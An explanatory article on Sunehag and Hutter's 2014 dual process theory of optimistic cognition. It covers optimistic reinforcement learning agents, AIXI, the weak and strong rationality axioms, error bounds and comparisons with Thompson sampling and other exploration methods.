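# Sunehag and Hutter's Dual Process Theory of Optimistic Cognition

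## What did Sunehag and Hutter propose?

In *A Dual Process Theory of Optimistic Cognition* (2014), the computer scientists Peter Sunehag and Marcus Hutter proposed an explanation of why it can help people and artificial learning agents to expect more of the world than the evidence supports. If someone adopts a hopeful hypothesis, does whatever would be best if it were true, and never meets anything that contradicts it, they have received what the hypothesis led them to expect, even if it is false about everything else. For instance, a woman moves to a coastal town because she believes that work there is steady and that the towns inland have none. Year after year, the work is steady. She may be wrong about the inland towns, but she has the living she hoped for. If she had thought the inland towns might pay better, an optimist like her would have tried them first.

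The paper appears on pages 2949 to 2954 of the proceedings of the Cognitive Science Society's 36th annual meeting, held in Quebec City in July 2014. The meeting's theme was the encounter between cognitive science and artificial intelligence. Sunehag and Hutter both worked at the Australian National University's school of computer science when they wrote the paper.

Sunehag and Hutter begin their abstract by describing optimism as a prevalent human bias. Its forms include self-serving beliefs, illusions of control (believing one controls events that one doesn't) and overly positive views of one's own future. Other researchers have linked optimism to success and happiness. Some have even described it as part of mental well-being, which conflicts with the usual idea that a healthy mind is realistic. Sunehag and Hutter even state that only people suffering from depression are realistic. Their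 argument doesn't need that claim, because its second half would hold for a learner with no moods. A learner in a partly unknown world has to explore, and optimism makes it explore systematically.

The abstract ends with the central claim, which concerns acting "greedily" on a hypothesis, meaning taking the actions that would be best if the hypothesis were true. If an agent acts this way on a hypothesis that is too optimistic about future rewards, either the rewards fail to arrive and reveal the error, or the agent keeps receiving good rewards despite the error. Sunehag and Hutter do not claim in the abstract that optimists see the world more accurately.

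### The psychology

*Unrealistic optimism* is the human tendency to expect better outcomes than the evidence supports. For example, a man opens a café on a street where he knows four cafés have closed in five years, yet he puts his own chance of closing near zero. If he is lucky, his belief will turn out to be true even though the evidence didn't support it. Jefferson, Bortolotti and Kuzmanovic (2017) therefore ask separately whether optimistic beliefs are typically false and whether they are irrational.

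Bayesian theory offers a compact way to describe the café owner. A reasoner starts from a prior belief and revises it as evidence comes in. In *Optimism as a Prior Belief about the Probability of Future Reward*, Stankevicius, Huys and colleagues (2014) treat the optimist as someone with a favourable prior. Experience can overcome such a prior, but they observe that optimistic beliefs sometimes resist evidence surprisingly well. This is awkward for any theory in which optimists are supposed to give up a hypothesis once evidence contradicts it.

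*Dual-process theory* names a family of psychological accounts that, according to a review by the psychologist Evans (2008), distinguish fast, automatic and unconscious mental processes from slow, deliberate ones. For example, someone setting off to visit a friend on a Saturday might turn towards the office out of habit, then notice the mistake and work out the right road. In the version that Evans and Stanovich prefer in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, the wrong turn is a default response from a rapid process, and it stands unless slower reasoning intervenes. They were answering critics of the whole family, and granted that some of the criticisms have force against some of the theories.

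In *A Rational Reinterpretation of Dual Process Theories*, Milli, Lieder and Griffiths (2021) ask why a mind should have two kinds of process rather than one or 93. They argue that a small number may be a sensible compromise, because more systems give the mind more options but make choosing between them take more time and effort. Sunehag and Hutter take a similar approach to optimism. It looks like a defect in human thinking, and they ask what a well-designed learner would gain from it.

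### Reinforcement learning and a row of six squares

The paper also draws on reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence that studies agents that learn from rewards. At each step the agent takes an action and receives an observation and a numerical reward. The *environment* is the rule that gives the next observation and reward, or their probabilities, for every history and action. An agent that does not know which environment it is in works with candidate environments, also called *hypotheses*. A *policy* is the rule that gives the agent's action after every history.

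Much of the theory in this field deals with Markov decision processes, in which what happens next depends only on the latest observation and action. Sunehag and Hutter drop this restriction and let the environment depend on the entire past. For example, a door might open only for a visitor who pressed a switch on another floor an hour earlier.

A simple example from Sunehag and Hutter (2015), in *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates the remaining terms. Six squares lie in a row. The agent starts on the leftmost square and can step left or right, but stepping against either end leaves it in place. The first square gives a reward of 0 per step, and each of the next four gives −1. The sixth gives either +1 or −1, and the agent does not know which, so there are two hypotheses, a good one (+1) and a bad one (−1).

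The *value* of a policy in an environment is the expected sum of future rewards, with later rewards discounted. The *discount factor*, written γ, is a number from 0 up to but not including 1, and each step of delay multiplies the weight of a reward by γ:

value = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after, and so on. Take γ = 0.9. Staying on the first square has a value of 0. If the good hypothesis is true, walking to the far end and remaining there brings four rewards of −1 and then +1 for ever, which comes to about 3.1 after discounting. If the bad one is true, the best an agent can do once it has reached the sixth square is to turn round and walk back. It will have collected −1 nine times by then, a discounted loss of about 6.1.

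Here the agent must choose between exploiting, which means doing what looks best given what it knows, and exploring, which means doing something partly for what it might learn. Nothing that happens on the first square gives the agent any information about the sixth, so it can find out about the sixth only by crossing four squares that it knows are bad.

Hutter had long since proposed an idealised agent, called AIXI, as an answer to how an agent should act when it knows almost nothing about its environment. *AIXIjs*, an online guide to AIXI and its variants, states the question behind the agent on its opening page: "what would constitute rational behavior if computation weren't an issue?" AIXI gives some weight to every environment that a computer program could produce, and more weight to those that shorter programs produce. It then follows the policy with the highest expected value under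 the weighted mixture. No real computer can carry out this calculation, so AIXI serves as a standard against which to measure practical agents.

A miniature version of AIXI, with just the two hypotheses about the sixth square and equal weight on each, can fail to explore. The trip is worth 3.1 in one case and −6.1 in the other, an average of −1.5. Staying put is worth 0, so the agent stays, and it keeps staying because it never receives the observation that might change its beliefs. The same agent would make the trip only if γ were above roughly 0.93, which would give distant rewards more weight.

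An optimistic agent uses the same two hypotheses and the same discount factor, but it acts on the highest value that any hypothesis allows. Here that value is 3.1, which is greater than 0, so the agent walks. If the sixth square gives +1, the agent stays there permanently. If it gives −1, the fifth step contradicts the good hypothesis and the agent goes home. The agent explores without a separate instruction to do so. Joel Veness and colleagues, who built a practical approximation of AIXI in 2011, had dealt with the same difficulty by adding random exploratory moves. The optimistic agent explores more systematically, because it goes where the reward might be highest and does not try to find out exactly how bad a bad option is.

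A false hypothesis can also be harmless in the row of squares. For example, the agent might act on the hypothesis that the sixth square gives +1 on each step of a first visit and −1 on any later visit, when it actually gives +1 on every visit. The agent walks to the end, collects +1 on each step it stays there and has no reason to leave, so it never discovers the error.

An obvious objection is that the optimist takes the walk even at even odds and γ = 0.9, when it is a losing bet by the agent's own calculation. In the 2015 article, Sunehag and Hutter reply that an agent often has to plan over a much shorter period than its designer cares about. For example, a program may maximise its score in one game of Pac-Man even though it will play a thousand. For a designer who wants reward over a million steps on the row of squares, nine bad steps are a small loss compared with an even chance of nearly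 a million good ones. This reply is good when the designer's horizon is long and mistakes are reversible, as they are on the row, but weaker when one wrong step can end the game.

At the same meeting in Quebec City, Neumann, Rafferty and Griffiths (2014) asked in *A bounded rationality account of wishful thinking* whether overestimating the chance of favourable outcomes could help people with limited cognitive resources make better decisions. Like Sunehag and Hutter, they modelled the limit as a restriction on how far ahead the decision maker looks.

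### The papers around it

Sunehag and Hutter had been working towards this theory for three years. In *Axioms for Rational Reinforcement Learning* (2011), they proved that an agent with consistent preferences over every possible bet must behave as if it assigned probabilities to the outcomes. They introduced optimism the following year in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012), which showed that an optimistic agent eventually acts as well as possible in any environment from a finite set that it knows in advance. *Optimistic AIXI* (2012) extended AIXI by giving it several sets of prior weights instead of one.

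Sunehag and Hutter then turned, in *Learning agents with evolving hypothesis classes* (2013), to agents that hold a limited set of explicit theories and generate new ones over time. They objected that ideal Bayesian agents are "neither practical nor a good model for how real science works". The 2013 paper is also the first in the sequence to bring in psychology. It discusses topics in cognitive science and cites Neil Weinstein's 1980 article on unrealistic optimism about future life events.

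Sunehag and Hutter had already made the mathematical point behind the 2014 paper's central claim in their 2012 paper on asymptotic optimality. There they noted that an agent whose optimistic hypothesis survives is "still acting optimally when optimizing for this incorrect hypothesis". The 2014 abstract uses the looser phrase "well rewarded" instead of "optimally", and the paper newly applies the point to human thinking.

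Sunehag and Hutter present the long version of the theory in their 2015 article, which runs 46 pages in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. They state in its first footnote that it combines and extends their conference papers of 2011 to 2014. They submitted it in December 2013, seven months before the Quebec City meeting, so they were developing the mathematical and psychological presentations at the same time. Its keywords are the four from the 2014 paper (rationality, optimism, optimality and reinforcement learning) plus "error bounds".

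The main text of the 2015 article does not return to the psychology. It covers agents, bets and environments, and does not discuss dual processes, well-being or depression. Its agents have one part that generates hypotheses and another that uses them to decide what to do. This division is the most likely counterpart of the two processes in the 2014 title, though Sunehag and Hutter do not make this comparison in the article. Almost the only trace of the earlier vocabulary is their use of "realist" for an agent that maximises expected value. They kept the link with cognition elsewhere. Hutter's online list of publications, *BibTeX of Marcus Hutter*, includes a 2015 encyclopedia entry by the two of them on algorithmic complexity, with "cognition" and "optimism" among its keywords.

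Few researchers have cited the 2014 paper. In mid-2026, its page at the Australian National University showed three citations in Scopus, a large database of academic literature.

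## How does the agent choose, and why can a false hypothesis pay?

Sunehag and Hutter build every agent in their 2015 article from two functions. The *hypothesis-generating function* G maps the history h to a finite set of candidate environments, G(h). The *decision function* f maps such a set to an action, so after history h the agent takes the action f(G(h)). The history affects the choice only through which candidates remain and what each predicts from then on.

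Two people planning a picnic might agree that the afternoon will bring either sunshine or rain and still disagree about whether to go. In the terms of the framework, they have the same G and a different f. A strictly rational decision function maximises a weighted average over the candidates, as AIXI does. The optimistic decision function, which sent the agent along the row of squares, uses no weights. It picks the policy π that maximises

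max V(π, ν) over all ν in G(h)

where V(π, ν) is the value of policy π in environment ν from the current history onwards.

Sunehag and Hutter keep the optimistic decision function the same and change G to suit what the agent knows. If the agent has a complete list of possible environments, G only has to remove the ones that turn out to be wrong. Otherwise, G also adds environments, but only while disagreements among the current candidates stay within a set budget. The framework also covers some older methods, such as Model Based Interval Estimation for Markov decision processes, which uses the data to put a confidence interval around each transition probability. Its G(h) is the set of all processes that fit inside the intervals, and it makes the optimistic decision based on that set.

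Sunehag and Hutter's 2014 abstract does not say which kind of mental process, fast or slow, generates hypotheses or chooses a plan, so any match is an interpretation. Generating hypotheses could plausibly be the fast process, since ideas about what might happen often come to mind without effort, and choosing a plan the slow one. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) gives this some support by likening agents that plan with a model of their environment to System 2 (slow, deliberate thought) and agents that act without a model to System 1 (fast thought). The optimistic decision function uses models to plan, so it would belong to System 2.

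G is hard to match with intuition because it also discards hypotheses, and checking a prediction against the facts looks more like deliberate thought. Alternatively, following the current policy could be the fast process and choosing a new hypothesis after a failure the slow one. This is closer to the account that Evans and Stanovich prefer, but it no longer matches the division between G and f.

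### The algorithm and three levers

The simplest optimistic agent lives in a deterministic environment, where each action after a given history has exactly one result. It starts with a finite set of candidate environments, written M, which includes the true one. The algorithm, which Sunehag and Hutter introduced in 2012, has four steps:

1. Among the environments still in the set, find the one that allows the highest value, and a policy that achieves it.
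2. Take the action that this policy gives, and receive an observation and a reward.
3. Discard every environment that predicted a different result, whether or not the agent was acting on it.
4. If the chosen environment is still in the set, return to step 2 with the same policy. If not, return to step 1.

When two environments tie in step 1, the 2012 version picks the one listed first. Step 3 needs to check only the latest observation and reward, because every environment still in the set has already matched all the earlier ones.

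Suppose an agent faces three levers, each of which gives a fixed reward on every pull. The agent has three candidate environments, and it does not know that the third is the true one.

| | Lever A | Lever B | Lever C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Hypothesis 2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| The truth | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

Hypothesis 1 allows the highest reward, 0.9 per pull, so the agent pulls A. It receives 0.2, which refutes hypothesis 1. The other two candidates predicted 0.2 for A, so they remain, and under both, B is the best lever. If hypothesis 2 comes first in the list, the agent acts on it and pulls B forever. It never finds out that C gives 0.1, not 0.5. This false belief about C doesn't reduce its reward, since B is the best lever.

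On the first pull, the agent received 0.2 when it could have had 0.7. An agent that gave the three candidates equal weight would have started with B, which has the highest average, and received 0.7. Optimism is therefore not the best approach to every problem, but it has the advantage of a guarantee that holds whichever candidate is true.

### Why the surviving hypothesis pays

Sunehag and Hutter prove that after some finite time the agent acts optimally, meaning that no policy could earn more reward from the position the agent has reached. Let μ be the true environment, ν* the hypothesis the agent ends up acting on, and π* the policy it follows.

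The contradictions must end, because the set of environments is finite and the agent never discards μ, which always predicts correctly. If the set contains |M| environments, the agent can discard at most |M| − 1 of them. After the last contradiction, it acts on ν* forever.

From then on, ν* correctly predicts every reward the agent receives, since the agent would have discarded it after a single wrong prediction. So the value the agent gets, V(π*, μ), equals the value it expected, V(π*, ν*).

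The agent chose ν* because no other environment in the set allowed a higher value. Since μ is also in the set, V(π*, ν*) must be at least as high as the best value that any policy can achieve in μ. Together, these steps give

V(π*, μ) = V(π*, ν*) ≥ max V(π, μ) over all policies π

No policy can do better in μ than the best one, so the two ends of the line are equal and the agent acts optimally even if ν* is false.

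The argument assumes that ν* stays the most favourable hypothesis for as long as it survives, which Sunehag and Hutter prove separately. Suppose that after ten steps another surviving environment, ν′, allowed a higher value than ν*. Both environments correctly predicted the first ten rewards, so at the start, following π* for ten steps and then doing whatever was best in ν′ would have had a higher value in ν′ than anything ν* allowed. The agent would therefore have chosen ν′ instead of ν*. This reasoning depends on multiplying by the same γ for every step of delay, so that the ranking of two possible futures doesn't change as they get closer.

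In a deterministic environment, an agent therefore gains nothing by repeating the optimistic choice at every step. Sunehag and Hutter call an agent "conservative" if it keeps its hypothesis until something contradicts it, and "liberal" if it chooses again at each step and may switch between tied hypotheses. Both kinds eventually act optimally.

If the truth is not in the set, the agent may run out of hypotheses. If one survives, the agent still receives exactly the rewards that hypothesis predicted, which is enough to justify the abstract's phrase "well rewarded". However, it loses the guarantee that nothing better was available. Suppose lever C gives a reward of 0.8, but no hypothesis in the set includes this possibility. The agent settles on B, receives 0.7 per pull as expected, and never tries C.

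However, the truth does not always have to be in the set. If the agent had started with only hypotheses 1 and 2, and the levers gave the rewards in the table, it would still have ended up on B. Hypothesis 2 is false, but it allows as much reward as the truth does. Sunehag and Hutter use this weaker condition later in the 2015 article, which requires only that some candidate be at least as favourable as the truth.

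Pessimistic hypotheses can also survive, but they offer no such protection. If the agent had a fourth candidate hypothesis, under which lever A pays 0.2 and the other two pay 0.1, and acted on the least favourable hypothesis, it would pull A, receive the 0.2 it expected and keep pulling A forever. Nothing would contradict its hypothesis, and it would receive 0.5 less on every pull than the best lever pays. An optimist whose set includes the true hypothesis can also remain wrong about levers it has not tried, but none of them can be better than the one it has settled on.

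### Counting the errors

The optimality theorem doesn't bound how long the agent takes to start acting optimally. A false hypothesis might survive for a thousand steps before it fails. Sunehag and Hutter therefore also bound the number of *ε-errors*, which are time steps at which the value of following the agent's policy is more than ε below that of following the best policy.

In their theorems every reward lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, an endless run of perfect rewards is worth 10, and all the rewards more than 44 steps away are together worth less than 0.1. Suppose that the agent's hypothesis survives the next 44 steps. The agent then receives exactly what the hypothesis predicted for those steps, and whatever happens afterwards can reduce the value by less than 0.1. An error larger than 0.1 can therefore occur only in the 44 steps before a contradiction, and there are at most |M|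 − 1 contradictions. In general,

number of ε-errors ≤ (|M| − 1) · (−ln(ε(1 − γ))) / (1 − γ)

For 11 environments, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the limit is about 460 steps. (The formula allows 46 steps per contradiction rather than 44 because Sunehag and Hutter replace a logarithm with a simpler, slightly larger expression.) A stricter standard of ε = 0.01 raises the limit to about 690. A longer view, with γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, raises it to about 6,900. The limit grows without bound as ε approaches zero, so the formula cannot replace the theorem about optimal behaviour.

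An ε-error is a poor decision rather than a poor reward. On the row of six squares, an agent that finds −1 at the far end has made five errors, one for each step out. The walk back brings four more rewards of −1 but no more errors, because walking back is then the agent's best option. A low error count is therefore less reassuring where a mistake is irreversible.

### Laws

The limit grows in proportion to the number of candidate environments. No agent can avoid this in general, and it makes the result useless for large sets. Twenty yes-or-no features give 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible descriptions. If each is a separate environment, the limit is about 48 million errors at γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1.

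Sunehag and Hutter improve on this by building environments out of *laws*. They treat an observation as a list of features, one of which is the reward. A law uses the history and the next action to predict some or all of these features. A set of laws defines an environment if, for every history and action, at least one law predicts each feature and no two laws give different predictions for the same feature.

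An observation that contradicts an environment contradicts at least one of its laws. The agent can then discard that law and every environment that uses it, so there can be no more contradictions than laws. In Sunehag and Hutter's example, the environment is a fixed list of binary features. Each feature has two laws, one making it always 0 and the other always 1, so 20 features give 40 laws. Each environment uses 20 of them. The true environment's 20 laws are never contradicted, so the agent can discard at most the other 20. This lowers the limit from 48 million errors to about 920.

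This example shows how the counting works, but an agent that saw the whole list at once would learn everything from its first observation. The difference matters more when the agent can examine only one feature at a time. Suppose there are 20 boxes, each of which either gives a reward of 1 every time the agent opens it or never gives a reward. An optimistic agent opens a box hoping for a reward. If it gets one, it keeps opening that box. If not, it discards the law that predicted the reward, which rules out half of the remaining environments. Even if every box is empty, the agent can be disappointed only 20 times.

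The agent discards the same environments whether or not they are described in terms of laws, so using laws improves the proven limit without changing the agent's behaviour. The improvement depends on the world having separable parts. Any set of environments fits the definition if each environment counts as one large law, but then the limit is no better than before.

Sunehag and Hutter compare laws to learning classifier systems, an older approach in which many small sub-agents each make predictions or recommendations in a limited range of situations. Most of these systems predict only reward, whereas laws also predict observations, so Sunehag and Hutter can treat a collection of laws as an optimistic agent and prove guarantees for it.

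### When the environment involves chance

A single observation can refute a deterministic hypothesis, but few observations are impossible if the environment involves chance. For example, a lever that gives a reward on 90% of pulls could fail ten times in a row. An agent that waited for a strict contradiction might never discard a hypothesis.

Sunehag and Hutter's solution is to discard hypotheses that have become too implausible. After each step, the agent calculates the probability of the whole history under each hypothesis, given the actions taken. It divides each probability by the highest one and discards any hypothesis whose ratio is below a threshold z between 0 and 1.

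Suppose a lever gives a reward on 90% of pulls under the first hypothesis and on 20% under the second, and the threshold z is 0.01. A failure has a probability of 0.1 under the first hypothesis and 0.8 under the second, so each failure divides the first hypothesis's ratio by eight. Two failures at the start reduce the ratio to 1/64, which is still above z. A third reduces it to 1/512, and the agent drops the first hypothesis.

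The agent may have been unlucky and dropped the true hypothesis. Sunehag and Hutter show that the probability of this ever happening is at most z(|M| − 1). The proof uses the ratio between the probability that a false hypothesis gives to the history and the probability that the true one gives. This ratio starts at 1 and on average neither rises nor falls, so the chance that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1 in 100. Adding up the chances for all the false hypotheses gives the bound. For 11 environments and z = 0.01, the agent keeps the true hypothesis with a probability of at least 90%. Lowering the threshold to 0.001 raises this to 99%, but false hypotheses then take longer to remove.

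As long as the agent never drops the true hypothesis, its policy eventually comes within any chosen ε of optimal and stays there. The proof relies on an earlier result of Hutter's that each false hypothesis either becomes so improbable that the agent drops it, or makes predictions that converge with the truth about everything that happens under the agent's own policy. The remaining hypotheses therefore give nearly the right value for that policy. The agent follows the most favourable of them, under which the highest possible value is at least the true optimum, so its policy must be close to optimal. It can still be badly wrong about actions it never tries, as with lever C.

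The agent can no longer keep one hypothesis until it fails. By chance it may reach a situation where another hypothesis gives a higher value, even though the first is still plausible, so it has to make the optimistic choice again at every step. To handle this in the proof, Sunehag and Hutter construct a composite environment that behaves at each step like the hypothesis the agent is using. The value of the agent's policy in this environment is at least as high as the best value that any single hypothesis allows.

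Chance also makes a finite list of candidates less realistic, because a lever's true rate of payment could be any number between 0 and 1. Sunehag and Hutter extend their results to some infinite sets by treating two environments as close when every policy always has nearly the same value in both. If a finite number of environments can represent all the others to within ε/2, the agent can work with those, though it may need a very large number of them.

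For environments that involve chance, Sunehag and Hutter prove a limit on the number of errors only for γ = 0, where the agent ignores everything after the next reward. They also use a different rule for discarding hypotheses, taken from an agent they had designed earlier with Tor Lattimore. The agent compares the highest and lowest rewards that the remaining hypotheses predict for its chosen action. If these differ by more than ε/4, the result counts as a test of the two hypotheses that predicted them, and the agent discards a hypothesis once its errors add up to more than chance could easily explain. With high probability, the number of ε-errors is then at most roughly proportional to |M|/ε². In a deterministic environment with γ = 0, the agent makes at most |M| − 1 errors however small ε is, because one wrong prediction rules out a hypothesis. Sunehag and Hutter conjecture that a result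 similar to the one for chance environments holds for larger γ.

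## What does optimism change for AIXI and other universal agents?

AIXI averages over its hypotheses, which decision theorists usually treat as the only rational way to choose under uncertainty. Because an optimistic agent doesn't average, it breaks a rule of rationality. Sunehag and Hutter identify that rule and argue that a learning agent can do without it.

### Two sets of axioms

They describe choices as bets. A bet is a list of rewards, one for each possible outcome. For example, a rain ticket might bring its holder 1 if it rains tomorrow and −1 if it stays dry. The opposite bet, a dry ticket, brings −1 if it rains and 1 if it doesn't. Sunehag and Hutter call an agent *strictly rational* if it satisfies four axioms:

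1. For every bet, the agent is willing to accept it, to reject it, or to do either.
2. It is willing to accept a bet exactly when it is willing to reject the opposite bet.
3. If it is willing to accept two bets, it is willing to accept any combination of them in positive amounts.
4. It always accepts a bet that brings a profit whatever happens.

An agent that satisfies the rationality axioms must behave as if it had a single probability for each outcome. With two outcomes, each bet is a point on a plane, and the acceptable bets fill the half on one side of a straight line through the origin. The slope of that line gives the probabilities. The agent accepts every bet with a positive expected reward and rejects every one with a negative expected reward. A policy can also count as a bet whose outcomes are whole histories, so the same axioms lead to an agent that maximises expected value under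 one mixture of environments, as AIXI does.

The axioms for *weak rationality* put the emphasis on rejection:

1. The agent either accepts or rejects each bet, and never both.
2. If it rejects a bet, it accepts the opposite bet.
3. If it rejects two bets, it rejects any combination of them in positive amounts.
4. It always rejects a bet that brings a loss whatever happens.

An agent that accepts a bet may now also accept the opposite bet. Sunehag and Hutter prove that these axioms yield a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. The agent accepts a bet if any distribution in the set gives it a positive expected reward.

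Suppose the set contains two distributions, one with a 30% chance of rain and one with 60%. The rain ticket is worth 0.2 under the second and the dry ticket is worth 0.4 under the first, so the agent likes both. If a bookmaker charges a fee of 0.1 for each ticket, the agent still likes both, but holding them together loses 0.2 whatever the weather.

Sunehag and Hutter reply that their agent makes one decision at a time, so it doesn't have to take both bets. An agent that compares whole policies would not buy the second ticket while it held the first, because the two together guarantee a loss. They also point out that some outcomes are visible only to those who bet, so an agent that declines such a bet misses early information that can raise its earnings later.

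A Bayesian can answer that a strictly rational agent that plans its whole life in advance already includes the value of what it would learn from each bet, and that no other policy has a higher expected value under its beliefs. Sunehag and Hutter largely agree. They consider the strict axioms appropriate for an agent that can plan its entire life, and offer the weak ones for agents that can't.

Sunehag and Hutter illustrate the difference with three options for which the agent knows only the range of possible returns. Option A returns between 0 and 0.3, option B between 0.7 and 0.8, and option C between 0.2 and 0.85. Even a weakly rational agent must not choose A over B, because A's highest possible return is below B's lowest. It may choose either B or C, and the optimist chooses C because 0.85 is the highest possible return.

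If every return within a range is equally likely, B averages 0.75 and C only 0.525, so a strictly rational agent that chooses once takes B. Suppose instead the choice comes up repeatedly and C's return never changes. Trying C once yields 0.225 less than B on average. C has about a 15% chance of beating 0.75, by 0.05 on average when it does, so the expected gain makes up for that loss after about 30 more choices. A strictly rational agent that planned far enough ahead would try C too.

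### What AIXI needs in order to succeed

On the row of six squares, the miniature AIXI never left the first square. A preference for simple hypotheses would not have helped, since a good sixth square is no simpler than a bad one. Sunehag and Hutter prove a theorem that identifies what this agent lacks. Let ξ be the weighted mixture and μ the true environment. The theorem has two conditions:

- **Dominance:** ξ gives every history at least some fixed fraction of the probability that μ gives it. This holds whenever the true environment has a positive weight in the mixture.
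- **Optimism:** from some time onwards, the highest value that any policy has in ξ is at least as high as the highest value that any policy has in μ.

If both conditions hold, AIXI's policy eventually comes within any chosen ε of optimal and stays there, with probability 1. A 1962 theorem of David Blackwell and Lester Dubins shows that, given dominance, AIXI's predictions about what happens under its own policy converge to the truth. The rest of the proof resembles the one for a surviving hypothesis and uses the second condition, which ensures that AIXI expects at least the highest value possible in μ.

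The miniature AIXI satisfies dominance, because it gives the true environment a weight of one half. But if the sixth square is good, the agent fails the optimism condition, because the best value is 0 in its mixture and 3.1 in the true environment. Sunehag and Hutter show that adding a far-fetched hypothesis can fix this. Suppose the agent gives a weight of only 1% to a new hypothesis, under which the sixth square gives an enormous reward, and splits the remaining weight equally between the original two. The agent will then walk to the sixth square if the hypothesized reward is above about 23 per step. When it arrives, it sees the real reward and drops the far-fetched hypothesis.

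Sunehag and Hutter acknowledge that the optimism condition is restrictive. The best value achievable in a mixture of environments is at most the weighted average of the best values achievable in each one. If the true environment is one of the more favourable ones, the mixture therefore tends to undervalue it until evidence rules out the others, and an agent that doesn't explore never collects that evidence.

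The optimistic version of AIXI uses several mixtures and acts on whichever allows the highest value. Every mixture must dominate the true environment, but only one needs to be optimistic about it at any given time, and which one can change over time. For example, an agent on the row could use one mixture that gives the good hypothesis 90% of the weight and another that gives it 10%. The walk is worth about 2.2 under the first mixture, so the agent makes the walk.

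Using several mixtures also makes the choice of weights less arbitrary, as Sunehag and Hutter noted when they introduced this agent in 2012. AIXI's weights depend on the lengths of programs, which vary with the programming language, and nobody has found a uniquely natural language. A designer could use several mixtures, perhaps one each for C, Haskell and lambda calculus. This gives the agent more chances to be optimistic, though none of these languages is guaranteed to produce a mixture that is optimistic about the world the agent is in.

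### Priors that stop an agent learning

Hutter conjectured that AIXI would eventually act optimally, at least on average over time, in every computable environment. Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010. Lattimore and Hutter explain in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) that Orseau's main idea was to show that AIXI eventually stops exploring.

How early it stops depends on its prior, the weights it starts with. Leike and Hutter's *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) constructs a "dogmatic prior" that can make AIXI follow almost any policy. This prior puts most of its weight on an environment that behaves like the ordinary mixture as long as the agent follows the chosen policy, but gives a reward of 0 forever after any departure. While the agent follows the policy, the environment and the mixture make identical predictions, so no observation can reduce the weight on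 that environment. If that weight is 99%, departing has an expected value of at most 1% of the maximum, so AIXI keeps following the policy as long as it expects more than that from doing so.

Leike and Hutter describe a task in which the agent earns a reward for each binary digit it predicts correctly. Under a dogmatic prior, AIXI can get only every third digit right, while random guessing would get half right. They conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, since a policy that is best under one prior can be terrible under another. They name optimism as one remedy.

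Optimism would work here because the dogmatic prior only adds a punishment, so it never gives any policy a higher value than the ordinary mixture does. An optimist that holds both can therefore always act on the ordinary mixture. The threat of punishment then doesn't affect its choices, though the agent still inherits the mixture's faults.

Lattimore and Hutter distinguish *strong* asymptotic optimality, where the agent's policy becomes as good as the best one and stays that way, from the *weak* form, where this holds only on average over time. They prove that no agent with a deterministic policy can achieve the strong form in all deterministic computable environments if its discounting is computable. This result applies to optimistic agents because they choose their actions deterministically. For example, suppose pressing "up" gives a reward of 0.5 and pressing "down" gives nothing. With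 γ = 0.9, an agent that achieves the strong form must, after some point, never press "down" three times in a row, because doing so loses too much reward. But in another environment, three such presses after that point would unlock a reward of 1 on every later press of "down", and the agent would never discover this because it never makes those three presses.

No computable agent can achieve even the weak form in this setting. Lattimore and Hutter construct an uncomputable agent that achieves it with the usual discounting, and show that no agent can achieve it under a form of discounting that makes the agent look further ahead as it ages.

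AIXI's reluctance to explore is sometimes sensible, as an example from Cohen, Catt and Hutter's *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) shows. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but the agent initially thinks there is an even chance that it will always give 0. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, trying the uncertain action once at the start is better than never trying it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0, the probability that it will always give 0 rises to 102/103, and another test is no longer worth the lost reward.

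An optimist whose set contained a hypothesis for every step at which the doubtful action might start giving reward would do much worse if the action never did. There would always be a remaining hypothesis that the action was about to start giving reward, so the agent would choose that action at every step and receive 0 forever. This is why Sunehag and Hutter give the decision function only a finite set of hypotheses at a time and limit how quickly new ones enter it.

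### Other ways to explore

In Thompson sampling, the agent draws one hypothesis at random, with probabilities that match its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while, and then draws again. On the row of squares, each draw has an even chance of sending it to the far end. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, prove that the expected gap between this agent's policy and the best one shrinks to zero in any countable class of environments that contains the truth. The agent can use the whole infinite class at once, and no mixture has to be optimistic. However, Thompson sampling may be slow to test an unlikely hypothesis. If the good hypothesis had a weight of one in a thousand, the agent would need about a thousand draws on average before it set off for the far end, whereas the optimist would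 leave immediately.

Leike and colleagues describe optimism and added exploration as ways to achieve asymptotic optimality where a purely Bayesian agent fails. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also recommends adding exploration to AIXI, and gives Thompson sampling as its example.

Other agents explore in separate phases. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp usually acts like AIXI, but when it expects to learn enough, it ignores reward for a period and seeks information. A later agent, Inq, is more likely to start such a period the more it expects to learn. According to Cohen and colleagues, BayesExp achieves weak asymptotic optimality in all computable environments, and Inq achieves strong asymptotic optimality with the usual discounting, which it can do because it acts partly at random. They call optimism simpler but say its guarantee covers only a restricted set of environments.

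Sunehag and Hutter call BayesExp irrational even by their weaker standard. An agent that seeks only information might choose option A, whose return is between 0 and 0.3, over option B because A's return is more uncertain, which an optimist would never do. The agents with the broadest guarantees therefore get them partly by trying things they already know to be bad, and this is acceptable only if they survive the trial.

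### Mistakes that cannot be undone

Hutter illustrated the danger with an environment in which one action leads to the maximum reward forever, the other leads to the minimum forever, and the agent can't tell which is which. Optimism doesn't help it choose, because each action leads to the maximum reward under one of the hypotheses. No other method does better. The usual guarantees still hold after the wrong choice, because an agent stuck with the minimum reward counts as acting optimally.

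The same problem limits results about total reward. Leike and colleagues prove that Thompson sampling's average loss per step, compared with the best informed policy, shrinks to zero if the agent can recover from its mistakes. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that the result is impossible without some such assumption, because the agent may fall into a trap.

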